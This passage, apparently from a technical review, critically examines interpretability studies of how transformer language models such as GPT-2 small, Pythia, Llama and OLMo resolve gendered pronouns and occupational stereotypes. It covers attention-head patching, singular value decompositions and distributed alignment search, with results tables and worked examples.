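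The claim that there is no dedicated circuit is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues base it on three related tasks, but in one of these the model must give a famous person's profession, not a pronoun. In at least one version of their classification, only the agreement and number-comparison tasks could count as a family with its own components, so they could not have found a pronoun family this way even if one existed.

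The result also fails to carry over to Pythia-160M, an open model with the same number of layers and heads. The table gives the change in the logit difference for three sets of components, which Zhang and colleagues selected separately in each model:

| Components | GPT-2 small, occupations | GPT-2 small, names | Pythia-160M, occupations | Pythia-160M, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important for most tasks (9 in each model) | +4.51 | +1.82 | +0.96 | +0.57 |
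| All agreement components (5 and 3) | +1.92 | +0.82 | −1.64 | −0.72 |
| Random set (22 in each model) | −1.63 | −0.61 | +2.12 | +0.73 |

In Pythia, the agreement components work against the correct pronoun, and a random set of components helps more than the ones that matter for most tasks. The nine general-purpose heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 0 to 2, while those in Pythia are mostly in layers 9 and 10. A list of heads from one model is a poor guide to where the other carries gender information, even though both models are small and have the same shape.

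## Studies that separate queries, keys and values

Researchers can separate what determines where a head attends from what it copies by patching its queries, keys and values one at a time, or by analysing the weight matrices that produce them. They have used both methods to study gender, but the published results describe what heads copy in much more detail than what determines where they attend.

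### Patching one vector at a time

Haklay and colleagues search for circuits in a graph that has a separate node for each component at each position in the text. When a head at position i can attend to position p, three edges join the two positions: one for the value at p, one for the key at p and one for the query at i. With an asterisk marking the replaced vector, patching each edge works like this:

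- **Value edge:** The attention weights stay the same, and the head mixes in vₚ* instead of vₚ. Its output changes by aᵢₚ W_O (vₚ* − vₚ).
- **Key edge:** The score for position p becomes qᵢ · kₚ* / √d. Softmax recalculates the weights on all positions, and the head mixes the original values in the new proportions.
- **Query edge:** The score for position p becomes qᵢ* · kₚ / √d, while the scores for all other positions keep the original query. Softmax again recalculates the weights, and the values stay the same.

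The formula for the value edge includes the attention weight, so if a head's attention weight on "nurse" is zero, patching the value at that word has no effect, however much gender information the word's vector holds.

Running the model once for every edge would take too long, so Haklay and colleagues estimate each effect from the change in the head's output:

effect ≈ (new output − old output) · ∇M

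M measures the model's answer, for example as a logit difference, and its gradient ∇M is the rate at which M changes with the head's output. The method calculates the head's new output exactly, including the softmax step. It approximates only the later layers, treating their response as linear.

Scoring each position separately also affects which edges look important. An edge can help the correct answer at one position and hurt it at another, so its scores cancel out when added up. On the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. By comparison, rankings made with a single method on different samples of sentences differed by only 3.9%.

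### Llama 3 on WinoBias

WinoBias is one of the three tasks in the study, alongside the names task and a task about comparing years. Haklay and colleagues ran it only on Meta's Llama 3 8B. They filled 33 pairs of sentence templates with single-token professions and added the unfinished sentence "The pronoun she refers to the", which the model has to complete with a profession.

The stereotype has a large effect on the answers. Each row of this table shows one kind of sentence with both pronouns, and the percentages cover the whole set of professions, not just doctors and nurses:

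| Sentence | Correct answer | Accuracy with "he" | Accuracy with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor offered apples to the nurse because … had too many of them | Doctor | 79.2% | 34.5% |
| The nurse offered apples to the doctor because … had too many of them | Nurse | 51.9% | 81.6% |
| The nurse offered apples to the doctor because … might like them | Doctor | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| The doctor offered apples to the nurse because … might like them | Nurse | 35.8% | 75.9% |

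Only the pronoun differs within a row, and both professions come before it, so the drop from 79.2% to 34.5% must arise at the pronoun or later.

Two explanations remain. A head near the end of the prompt might attend to "nurse" because the word's stereotypical gender matches "she", which would be selection. Or a head might attend to "she" and copy female-associated information that makes "nurse" a more likely answer, without attending to "nurse". The first explanation predicts strong query edges at the end of the prompt and strong key edges from "nurse", while the second predicts a strong value edge from "she".

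Haklay and colleagues tested whether circuits that distinguish positions can be smaller than circuits that don't. They used sentences with "she" whose correct answer is the stereotypically male profession, and kept only those that Llama 3 got wrong. The graph for their main set averages 33.8 million edges. Circuits that distinguish positions gave the same answer as the full model at much smaller sizes than the others, but Haklay and colleagues show sizes and success rates only as curves. They do not report which type of edge dominates, and they consider the analysis of individual components outside the scope of their study.

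Even a full count of the edges would need careful interpretation, because the model has to name a profession. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the last word gives "nurse" an attention weight of 0.6, "doctor" 0.2 and all other words 0.2. The head copies the name of whichever profession it attends to, so its push toward the correct answer, "doctor", over "nurse" is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Suppose also that the stereotype is only in the key at "nurse", which matches "she" better than the key at "doctor" does.

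Replacing that key with one that matches no better than the key at "doctor" gives each of the two nouns a weight of one third. This raises the push by 0.4, to 0. Replacing the value at "nurse" with a neutral one raises the push by 0.6, to +0.2. The value edge gets the higher score even though the stereotype enters entirely through the key, because the value carries the word "nurse" itself.

This problem is likely in the actual experiment because Haklay and colleagues replaced activations with averages over 16 prompts that mixed both pronouns and both kinds of stereotype. Such an average removes the profession's identity as well as its gender. They used it to find the whole circuit for resolving the pronoun, and they point out that swapping between specific kinds of prompt would isolate only part of that circuit. That narrower comparison would be more useful for studying how the stereotype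 enters. For example, swapping only "she" and "he" would leave the value edges from both professions at exactly zero.

The full model gave the stereotypical answer to every prompt in this test, but small circuits often gave the correct one. The stereotypical answers returned as Haklay and colleagues added more edges to the circuits. They suggest that some components influence both answers. The stereotype could instead depend on many weaker connections in addition to those that contribute most to resolving the pronoun. Without a breakdown by component, there is little evidence to favor either explanation.

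### What a head copies when attention is fixed

Dunefsky and Cohan study copying alone, using a vector for each head whose dot product with a word's residual stream x gives c. If g is the direction that separates "she" from "he", and M is the head's value matrix followed by its output matrix, then c = g · (M x) = (Mᵀ g) · x, so the vector is Mᵀ g. It depends only on the model's weights, so researchers can calculate it without running the model on any sentences. For two heads in a row, the vector becomes Mᵀ(early) Mᵀ(late) g. MLP layers are not linear, so Dunefsky and Cohan replace each one with a linear approximation, taken at a point where the layer favours neither "she" nor "he". In the cases they checked, including normalisation barely changed the vectors' directions.

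In GPT-Neo-1.3B, they compared the length of each head's vector with the effect of patching that head between prompts with male and female names. They did this for "she" against "he" and again for "her" against "him". The patching effects are changes in the logit difference:

| Head | Vector length, she/he | Patching effect, she/he | Vector length, her/him | Patching effect, her/him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
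| 18-11 | 237.3 | Below 0.6 | 157.0 | Below 0.4 |
| 17-14 | 236.2 | 5.0 | 159.2 | 2.9 |
| 13-11 | 186.4 | 3.1 | 145.0 | 1.9 |
| 15-13 | 145.4 | 1.2 | 112.3 | 1.9 |

Head 18-11 has a vector about as long as head 17-14's but less than an eighth of the effect, possibly because it rarely attends to the name. This explanation cannot be tested with the method, which treats attention weights as constants and so leaves out any effect of changes in where the head attends.

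The heads also seem to read the same information for both kinds of pronoun. Dunefsky and Cohan found that the she/he and her/him vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 for head 13-11 and at least 0.98 for the other three, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Across about a million tokens of ordinary text, the two dot products for head 17-14 also rose and fell together closely, with an R² of 0.96.

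### The same features for pronouns and occupations

Dunefsky and Cohan then asked whether these features also affect which occupations the model predicts. Their prompts give a name, as in "My friend Jane is an excellent", and the model supplies the job, the reverse of "The nurse said that". The occupation score adds the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and subtracts those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor".

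Patching a single pair of prompts pointed to routes that start at the name and pass through heads 6-6 and 9-1, which also begin the route for pronouns. At the name, the vectors for occupations and pronouns had a cosine similarity of 0.966, or 0.977 when the route also included an early MLP layer. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model uses the same features to choose a pronoun and to choose an occupation.

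The similarity figures alone are weaker evidence than they look, because both routes pass through the same two heads, and each head in this model compresses a vector of 2,048 numbers into 128. Two unrelated directions might also look similar after both compressions. Sending a direction unrelated to gender back through the two heads would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared route.

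Other results support the conclusion more directly. On 600 prompts, the dot product between the name's vector and the occupation vector accounted for 88% of the variation in the occupation score. In ordinary text, the tokens with the highest dot products were mostly female names, such as "Rita" and "Catherine", and those with the lowest included "husband", "brother" and "his". So the feature appears to represent gender in general rather than a particular link between names and jobs.

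Dunefsky and Cohan also changed the feature and observed the effect. They paired male and female names and measured how far apart each pair was along the occupation vector. They then added that difference to the male name just before layer 6:

| Prompt | Occupation score | Score for "she" minus "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Male name | −2.95 | −5.14 |
| Male name, difference added once | −0.55 | – |
| Male name, difference added twice | +4.88 | +4.88 |
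| Female name | +5.01 | +5.04 |

Averaged over prompts, adding twice the difference made the model treat male names almost exactly like female ones, for both jobs and pronouns. The edit makes "nurse" a likely job for Mike and also leads the model to call him "she". Scores for individual prompts still differed from those of their female counterparts, by an average of 1.3 for occupations and 2.1 for pronouns.

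Adding the difference once closed about 30% of the gap, and adding twice as much had more than three times the effect. If the output depended only on this feature and responded linearly, adding the difference once would have closed the whole gap. The results therefore suggest that assuming fixed attention and a linear response leaves something out. Other gender information in the name may have counteracted the smaller edit. Attention may also have shifted, because changing the vector at the name changes its keys as well as its values. The experiment is good evidence that pronouns and occupations share a feature, but it does not show that the feature works only through copying.

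In these prompts, the stereotype also enters later than in "The nurse said that". A head that copies "female" from "Jane" passes on a conventional attribute of the name, and later layers or the output vectors for the job titles must supply the stereotyped link from "female" to "nurse". In "The nurse said that", the association must arise before or during the copying, because the head has to take female-associated information from a noun without lexical gender. A gender feature shared by both tasks therefore does not show that the stereotype enters at the same point in each.

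### Separate directions within a head

A head can do several jobs at once, so assigning it a single role may be too coarse. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular value decomposition to split both the selection and copying parts of every head in GPT-2 small into smaller parts. This method rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple operations. Each operation measures how far a vector points in one direction, multiplies the result by a fixed number called the singular value, and writes the product along another direction.

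They decomposed two matrices for each head. One combines the query and key matrices and determines the attention scores, and the other combines the value and output matrices. The first splits into 64 directions and the second into 65, one of which comes from the bias terms. They also decomposed the matrices of the MLP layers.

Each direction then received a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the direction to keep. Training adjusted the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while making the masks as small as possible. When its mask falls to zero, a query–key direction disappears from the attention score, whereas a copying direction or a direction in an MLP layer receives its input from a similar prompt with a different answer.

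For the gendered-pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues used the kind of prompt that Mathwin and Corlouer had studied, such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". Removing 96.8% of the directions lowered accuracy only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75, but the reduced model's predictions matched those of the full model on only 86% of the prompts.

All the gender directions they describe come from the value–output matrices. To label a direction, they looked at which words become more likely when the head writes along it. They also measured its average strength at the prediction position after male and female names:

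| Head | Words it favours | Strength, male names | Strength, female names | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7 | his, he, himself | +0.12 | −0.45 | 1.00 |
| 11-8 | his, him, he | +0.13 | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| 10-9 (strongest direction) | her, she, herself | −0.27 | +0.65 | 1.00 |
| 10-9 (next strongest) | her, she, herself | −0.24 | +0.51 | 0.82 |
| 11-7 | herself, her, hers | +0.76 | +0.77 | Nearly 0 |

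Heads 9-7 and 10-9 are the two late heads that Mathwin and Corlouer had found reading gender from "is". The agreement is reassuring because the methods differ, although the model and type of prompt are the same.

The direction in head 11-7 clearly favours feminine words, but it is equally active after "David" and "Mary", so it does not distinguish the two names. Its singular value is the largest in the table, more than twice the next largest, so someone who looked only at the head's matrices might mistake it for the model's main gender component.

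A direction's strength also depends on more than copying. If u is the direction along which the head reads, its strength is

strength = Σⱼ aⱼ (u · xⱼ)

apart from a bias term. This has the same form as the push formula, with attention weights multiplying what each word contributes. The change in head 10-9 from −0.27 to +0.65 could therefore come from different information at the words it attends to, from different attention weights, or from both. For these prompts, different information is the more plausible main source, since the late heads attend to "is" whoever the sentence is about. Ahmad and colleagues do not measure the two contributions separately.

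### Swapping and amplifying the gender directions

To test whether these directions affect the answer, Ahmad and colleagues gave each one the average strength it has for the opposite gender. They added the resulting change to the final residual stream, after all the layers, so it could act only on the output scores. They also tried multiplying the change by a factor. The table gives the logit of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one:

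| Change | Male names | Answers switched to "she" | Female names | Answers switched to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.53 | – | +2.84 | – |
| Swapped | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| Swapped, doubled | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| Swapped, multiplied by 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

With a factor of 20, the difference falls to about −42 for male names and −41 for female ones. Ahmad and colleagues highlight this complete reversal as evidence that the directions cause the pronoun choice, but it is poor evidence of what the model normally does. A difference of −42 means odds of more than a billion billion to one, far beyond the model's usual preferences. Adding enough of any vector that favours "she" over "he" will also reverse the answer, whether or not the model relies on that vector.

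The plain swap is more informative because it keeps the directions within their usual range. After male names, it reverses most answers. After female names, it removes nearly two thirds of the preference for "she" but rarely changes the answer, so something else must support "she". The MLP layers are candidates, since layers 10 and 11 had the largest direct effect on the output in Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit.

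How heads select words on this task remains unclear. Ahmad and colleagues trained query–key masks for it, but the 96.8% figure combines the directions from all the matrices. They show the query–key masks in detail only for the task about Mary and John, though they also describe query–key directions for comparing years.

In head 9-6, which helps select the right name, one query–key direction separates people from actions. It gives an average score of +3.5 to words such as "Mary" and −4.4 to words such as "went". A second direction responds to names in general, and a third to the first token of any text. A similar decomposition of a head that attends from "she" to "nurse" could show whether one direction matches gender while others respond to position or to nouns that refer to people.

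### Tracing why a head attends to a word

A newer method traces the causes of selection itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from a single case of strong attention and look for the information responsible. They too decompose the combined query–key matrix. For a head at word d attending to an earlier word s, the attention score before scaling and softmax becomes

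score = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Each term pairs a direction uₖ at the attending word with a direction vₖ at the attended word, and σₖ is the singular value. If one pair matched gender, "she" would point strongly along its u and "nurse" along its v. Their method, ACC++, goes through the following steps, first for the attending word and then for the attended one:

1. Split the word's residual stream into the contributions of all earlier heads and MLP layers, plus the original token vector.
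2. Measure each contribution along each direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a possible "signal".
3. Estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight, taking into account that all the words compete for attention.
4. Remove the most influential signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold, such as 2.5 times the weight each word would get if attention were spread evenly.
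5. Repeat the process for the earlier heads that sent the signals.

The method needs only one run of the model and no counterfactual sentence, so researchers don't have to choose between "man", "farmer" and "that person" as a replacement for "nurse". Its edges show what makes a head attend to a word, which Dunefsky and Cohan leave out, but not what the head then copies.

The clearest results come from indirect-object sentences, like the one about Mary and John. Franco and colleagues found that name mover head 9-9 in GPT-2 small uses different signals to select the right name in different sentences. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal whose automated description is "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, that signal cannot identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about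 repeated or parallel structure.

A head that links "she" to "nurse" might use gender in one sentence and word order in another. If so, averaging over WinoBias sentences, as most studies do, would combine the two into a single effect.

The labels are uncertain. A language model writes each label from examples of text in which the signal is strong, and also judges whether the label fits. By a statistical test, labels fitted better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

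Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to gender, but only to the task of predicting a pronoun from a name. The circuits are small, averaging 27 components and 28 signals in GPT-2 small, compared with 85 and 154 for the indirect-object sentences. In Gemma-2 2B, they average 8 components and 7 signals. The circuits may be small because each sentence has only one person, so a head can find the right word without matching gender, but Franco and colleagues do not test this explanation. For the gender task, they report the size of the circuits, their overlap with circuits from other methods, and the number of directions per signal, which is most often one. They give no descriptions of the signals, and the prompts contain no occupations.

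The method could address selection directly in the nurse and farmer example. A researcher could trace the attention of head 5-10 in GPT-2 small from "she" to "nurse", and check whether the signals at "nurse" also appear at words with lexical gender, such as "woman". However, ACC++ can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it does not trace what caused that layer to produce it. If early MLP layers add the female association to "nurse", as the account of factual recall suggests, the trace would end at the layer that added it.

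## Experiments with competing pronouns in larger models

Most of the prompts discussed so far contain one main source of gender information, such as an occupation or a name. Ordinary text often contains several conflicting ones. A text may use "they" for a technician and "she" for a customer, while the model associates technicians with "he". To refer to the technician again, the model has to find the pronoun the text used for that person.

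Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, built a dataset called RUFF to test this, with over 5 million short texts about people in 60 occupations. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used it to look inside language models. One of their examples has three parts:

- An introduction states the technician's pronoun: "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day."
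- A distractor sentence describes someone else: "The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply."
- The task sentence has a gap: "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair."

The context supports "they", the latest pronoun is "she", and the stereotype is "he".

Two annotators each filled in the missing pronouns in 600 such texts with 99.8% accuracy. Across 37 model variants, a single distractor sentence lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. Models that process text from left to right got steadily worse as Gautam and colleagues added distractors, and they repeated the distractor's pronoun in a growing share of their errors. With five distractors, Llama 2 70B was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the test's four pronouns.

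A model can also succeed on RUFF by repeating the first pronoun in the text, which is always the correct one, without linking it to anyone.

### Three proposed mechanisms

Trinley and colleagues propose three mechanisms, which give different answers in the example:

- **Binding** retrieves the pronoun that the text states for the technician, "they".
- **Recency** repeats the latest pronoun, "she".
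- **Stereotype** supplies the pronoun that the model associates with technicians, "he", whatever the text says.

The study covered ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, all trained to follow instructions. Only the six smallest, with up to 13 billion parameters, were used in the full search for mechanisms and the experiments on heads. Each text had at most one distractor. The prompt asked which pronoun fills the gap and listed "he", "she" and "they" in random order.

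Unlike "The nurse said that", this prompt includes a list of pronouns. A head that copies whichever pronoun it attends to can therefore favour any of the three answers, depending only on where it attends.

Accuracy ranged from 52% to 94% without a distractor and from 43% to 82% with one. The distractor's pronoun always differs from the correct one, so a model that relied only on recency would get every text with a distractor wrong. A model that relied only on stereotypes would be right about a third of the time. The best models must therefore use the stated pronoun, or at least repeat the first pronoun in the text.

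Trinley and colleagues identified each model's stereotypes by recording which pronoun it preferred for each occupation when the task sentence stood alone. In several models, the preferred pronoun varied surprisingly little by occupation. OLMo-1B and Qwen-7B chose "he" for almost every occupation, OLMo-7B chose "she" for nearly all of them, including engineers and surgeons, and Llama-70B mostly chose "they". In these models, the "stereotype" mechanism is closer to a default pronoun than to an association between gender and particular jobs.

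### How a head can find the right person

Research on entity binding, the problem of keeping track of which things in a text belong together, shows how a model might find the technician's pronoun. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied Llama-7B on texts that place objects in seven labelled boxes and end with a prompt such as "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. It works in four steps:

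1. At the first mention of Box F, some heads collect information about that part of the text.
2. At the second mention of F, other heads pick up this information, including the position of the correct object.
3. A third group copies the position to the end of the prompt.
4. The position enters the queries of a final group of heads, which attend to the object, such as "apple", and copy it.

Prakash and colleagues checked what the heads carry by patching in values from texts about different boxes and objects. When the patched heads were ones that carry position, and the values came from a text whose answer was the third object, the model tended to name the third object in the original text. The earlier heads therefore control which object is selected, and the final group copies it.

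In the box circuit, the final heads take the object from its own position rather than from a combined record stored at the box label. A similar circuit for pronouns would locate the technician's sentence and then attend to "they". In the binding mechanism that Trinley and colleagues describe, the model instead retrieves the technician and the pronoun as a single unit.

Position becomes unreliable in longer texts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 groups of linked words. The models relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups, but in the middle of the longest lists, position explained only about 20% of their answers. The models also used the word in the question, which identifies its group, and a direct pointer to the answer.

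When the text mentions only two people, as in the technician example, one is first in the list and the other is last. If these results carry over to pronouns, the models should depend heavily on the order of the two sentences.

### Which gender cues GPT-2 relies on

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, found that GPT-2 favors recent information. They used Wikipedia biographies in which two to six gender cues, such as a first name, "actor" and "he", come before the pronoun the model has to predict. They then replaced the value vector at one cue in one layer with the corresponding vector from a version of the text in which every cue had the opposite gender.

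In GPT-2, replacing the later cues generally lowered the probability of the correct pronoun most, except in texts whose only cues were a first name and a last name, where the first name mattered more. In BERT, the first cue mattered most.

Replacing only the values tests copying by heads, but the size of the effect also depends on the attention weight. A later cue could therefore have a larger effect because heads attend to it more, because it carries clearer gender information, or both. The causal mask in GPT-2 also favours later cues, because heads can copy gender information only from earlier cues to later ones.

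Relying on the latest cue leads to the wrong pronoun in RUFF but not in the biographies, where all the cues agree. The biographies do not test stereotypes, because Amirzadeh and colleagues used only names, pronouns and words with lexical gender as cues.

### Distributed alignment search

The residual stream at a single position contains many kinds of information, and ordinary activation patching replaces all of them at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to find the part that carries one particular kind. For binding, the method works like this:

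1. Choose a base text that states "they" for the technician and a source text that states "she". If binding works as proposed, transferring the bound pronoun from the source should make the model answer "she" in the base text.
2. Run the model on both texts and save the residual stream at the prediction position in one layer.
3. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix, which expresses them along new axes without losing information.
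4. Replace some of the base vector's new coordinates with those of the source vector.
5. Rotate the result back and let the model finish the base text from that layer.
6. Compare the answer with the predicted one, and use gradient descent over many pairs of texts to improve the rotation.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why the rotation helps. Suppose the bound pronoun lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and unrelated information lies along (−0.8, 0.6). The base vector (2, 1) has coordinates 2 and −1 along these directions, and the source vector (−2, −1) has coordinates −2 and 1. Replacing only the base's pronoun coordinate gives −2 and −1, which rotates back to (−0.4, −2.2). Both original numbers have changed, although the method transferred only the pronoun information. Swapping either original number alone would have mixed the pronoun with the unrelated information.

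The replaced coordinates define a subspace. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method so that training also determines how many coordinates to replace. Trinley and colleagues used this version and measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. In each model's best layer, this accuracy was between 0.60 and 1.00 for all three mechanisms.

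These scores are hard to judge because Trinley and colleagues report no baseline for random rotations. In the 2023 study that extended the method, random rotations scored about 0.50 to 0.60 on a yes-or-no task. A model that usually answers "he" could also match many predictions by default.

Two other concerns apply less strongly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, but they used non-linear transformations, and a rotation is linear. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that swapping a subspace can change an answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

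### Do the subspaces overlap?

Trinley and colleagues trained rotations for the three mechanisms and tested each rotation on three diagnostic datasets. In each dataset, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source text, which is meant to isolate the third. Each cell shows the accuracy of the binding, stereotype and recency rotations, in that order:

| Model | Dataset isolating binding | Dataset isolating stereotype | Dataset isolating recency |
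|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.55 / 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.55 / 0.59 / 0.68 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.36 / 0.50 / 0.83 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.63 / 0.89 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.30 / 0.33 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.35 / 0.34 / 0.74 |
| OLMo-13B | 0.56 / 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.82 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.73 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.51 / 0.70 / 0.12 | 0.44 / 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.26 / 0.14 / 0.99 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.34 / 0.37 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.39 / 0.90 |

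Recency is clearly different from binding and stereotype. The recency rotation scores highest on the recency dataset in all six models, and lowest on the stereotype dataset. The binding and stereotype rotations score within 0.16 of each other everywhere except in Gemma-9B, where the gap reaches 0.26. Trinley and colleagues conclude from this that binding and stereotype behave as one overlapping subspace.

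However, similar scores are only indirect evidence of overlap, because two rotations can succeed about equally often while acting on different directions, and the study does not compare the directions. The evidence for a separate binding subspace is also weak, because the binding rotation never scores highest on the dataset meant to isolate binding.

It is unclear how well the datasets separate the mechanisms. In two of the three printed examples, the source text contains only one pronoun, but the label gives a different pronoun as the most recent. The printed examples may omit a distractor sentence. If the actual source texts also lacked that sentence, they could not separate recency from the stated pronoun.

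The layer numbers are unreliable too. For recency in OLMo-7B, the best layer is 16 in one table, 0 in another and 6 in the text. The claim that the three mechanisms are at different depths therefore needs checking, especially since they all share layer 8 in Llama-8B.

### A mixture of the three mechanisms

To see how the mechanisms combine, Trinley and colleagues inserted the source text's whole residual stream vector into the base run at the prediction position. They then fitted a simple formula to the resulting probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". If binding predicts pronoun b, recency predicts r and stereotype predicts s, the score of a pronoun p is

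score(p) = w_B · [p = b] + w_R(r) · [p = r] + w_S(s) · [p = s]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Binding has one weight, while recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for each pronoun, making seven in total. The table shows how similar the formula's probabilities are to the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Model | All three | Without binding | Without recency | Without stereotype | Binding only |
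|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.949 |
| Llama-70B | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.908 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.945 | 0.884 |
| OLMo-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.959 |
| OLMo-32B | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.980 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.874 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.962 | 0.954 | 0.898 |
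| Qwen-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.936 | 0.864 |

The full formula reaches 0.915 to 0.995. Removing binding usually makes little difference, but removing recency and stereotype together causes the largest drop in eight of the ten models. Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, and that the combination explains 91% to 99.5% of their behaviour.

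The percentages are misleading because Jensen–Shannon similarity measures how close the formula's probabilities are to the model's, not how often its predictions are correct. Suppose a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A formula that ignored the text and gave each pronoun one third would still score 0.92. It would score only 0.54 if the model were certain of one pronoun. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose approach the pronoun study follows, report this kind of baseline for their own task, where equal probabilities scored 0.44 to 0.57 and their full formula scored 0.94 to 0.96. Without such a baseline for pronouns, it is unclear how much the three mechanisms explain.

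The comparison also favours recency and stereotype, which together have six of the seven weights. In OLMo-1B and Qwen-7B, where the stereotype is almost always "he", the stereotype weight can capture a general preference for "he". With one distractor, Qwen-7B was right 90.5% of the time when the answer was "he" but only 3.7% of the time when it was "they".

In OLMo-13B, removing binding improves the fit by 0.022, and binding alone scores higher than all three mechanisms together. The full formula includes the formulas with fewer mechanisms as special cases with some weights set to zero, so if fitted perfectly, it could not score lower than they do on the same data. Differences of this size may therefore come from the fitting procedure.

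The formula also describes runs the researchers altered, and ordinary runs suggest a larger role for the stated pronoun. Removing binding from the formula barely changes its fit for Gemma-9B, yet the model answers correctly on 80% of texts with a distractor, where relying on recency always gives the wrong answer.

### Removing groups of heads

Trinley and colleagues' experiments on individual heads drew on *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which found two kinds of copying heads in models such as Llama 2 7B. Token-level heads attend to the next token to be copied and repeat it. Concept-level heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry the meaning of the whole word. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-level heads, the model paraphrased a passage it had previously copied word for word. Removing concept-level heads harmed translation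 but not the copying of nonsense.

Trinley and colleagues suggest that binding and stereotype use concept-level heads, because both link a pronoun to an occupation, and that recency uses token-level heads. Feucht and colleagues had identified a head as concept-level if its output just before a word raised the probability of that word's second token. Pronouns such as "he" have only one token, so Trinley and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of head by changing the order of two sentences instead.

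In one version of the text, the technician ("he") comes before the customer ("she"), and in the other the customer comes first. To find concept-level heads, the researchers took each head's output at the prediction position in the technician-first version and inserted it into the customer-first version. They looked for heads that made "he" more likely. For token-level heads, they transferred outputs in the opposite direction and looked for heads that made "she" more likely. They used 50 examples to identify heads of each kind and another 50 to measure accuracy after setting those heads' outputs to zero:

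| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy before and after | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

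In the concept-level results, removing 11 heads lowers the accuracy of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B below the one third expected from guessing. Removing 11 random heads lowers it by 0.07 in OLMo-1B and 0.00 in OLMo-7B, so a small group of heads is important for the correct answer in these models. Llama-8B's accuracy falls by only 0.04, or two of the 50 examples, and removing random heads lowers it by the same amount.

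Removing token-level heads raises accuracy in Llama-8B and Qwen-7B. Trinley and colleagues report a gain of 0.40 for Llama-8B, but the accuracies they give differ by 0.28. For OLMo-7B, they report a loss of 0.36, but the accuracies differ by 0.26. They describe token-level copying as spread over many heads with small effects, which does not fit Qwen-7B, where removing a single head nearly doubles accuracy.

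### What the sentence-order test selects

The concept-level score may not identify heads that bind a pronoun to a person. Take three idealised heads, and let +1 be a push toward "he" and −1 a push toward "she":

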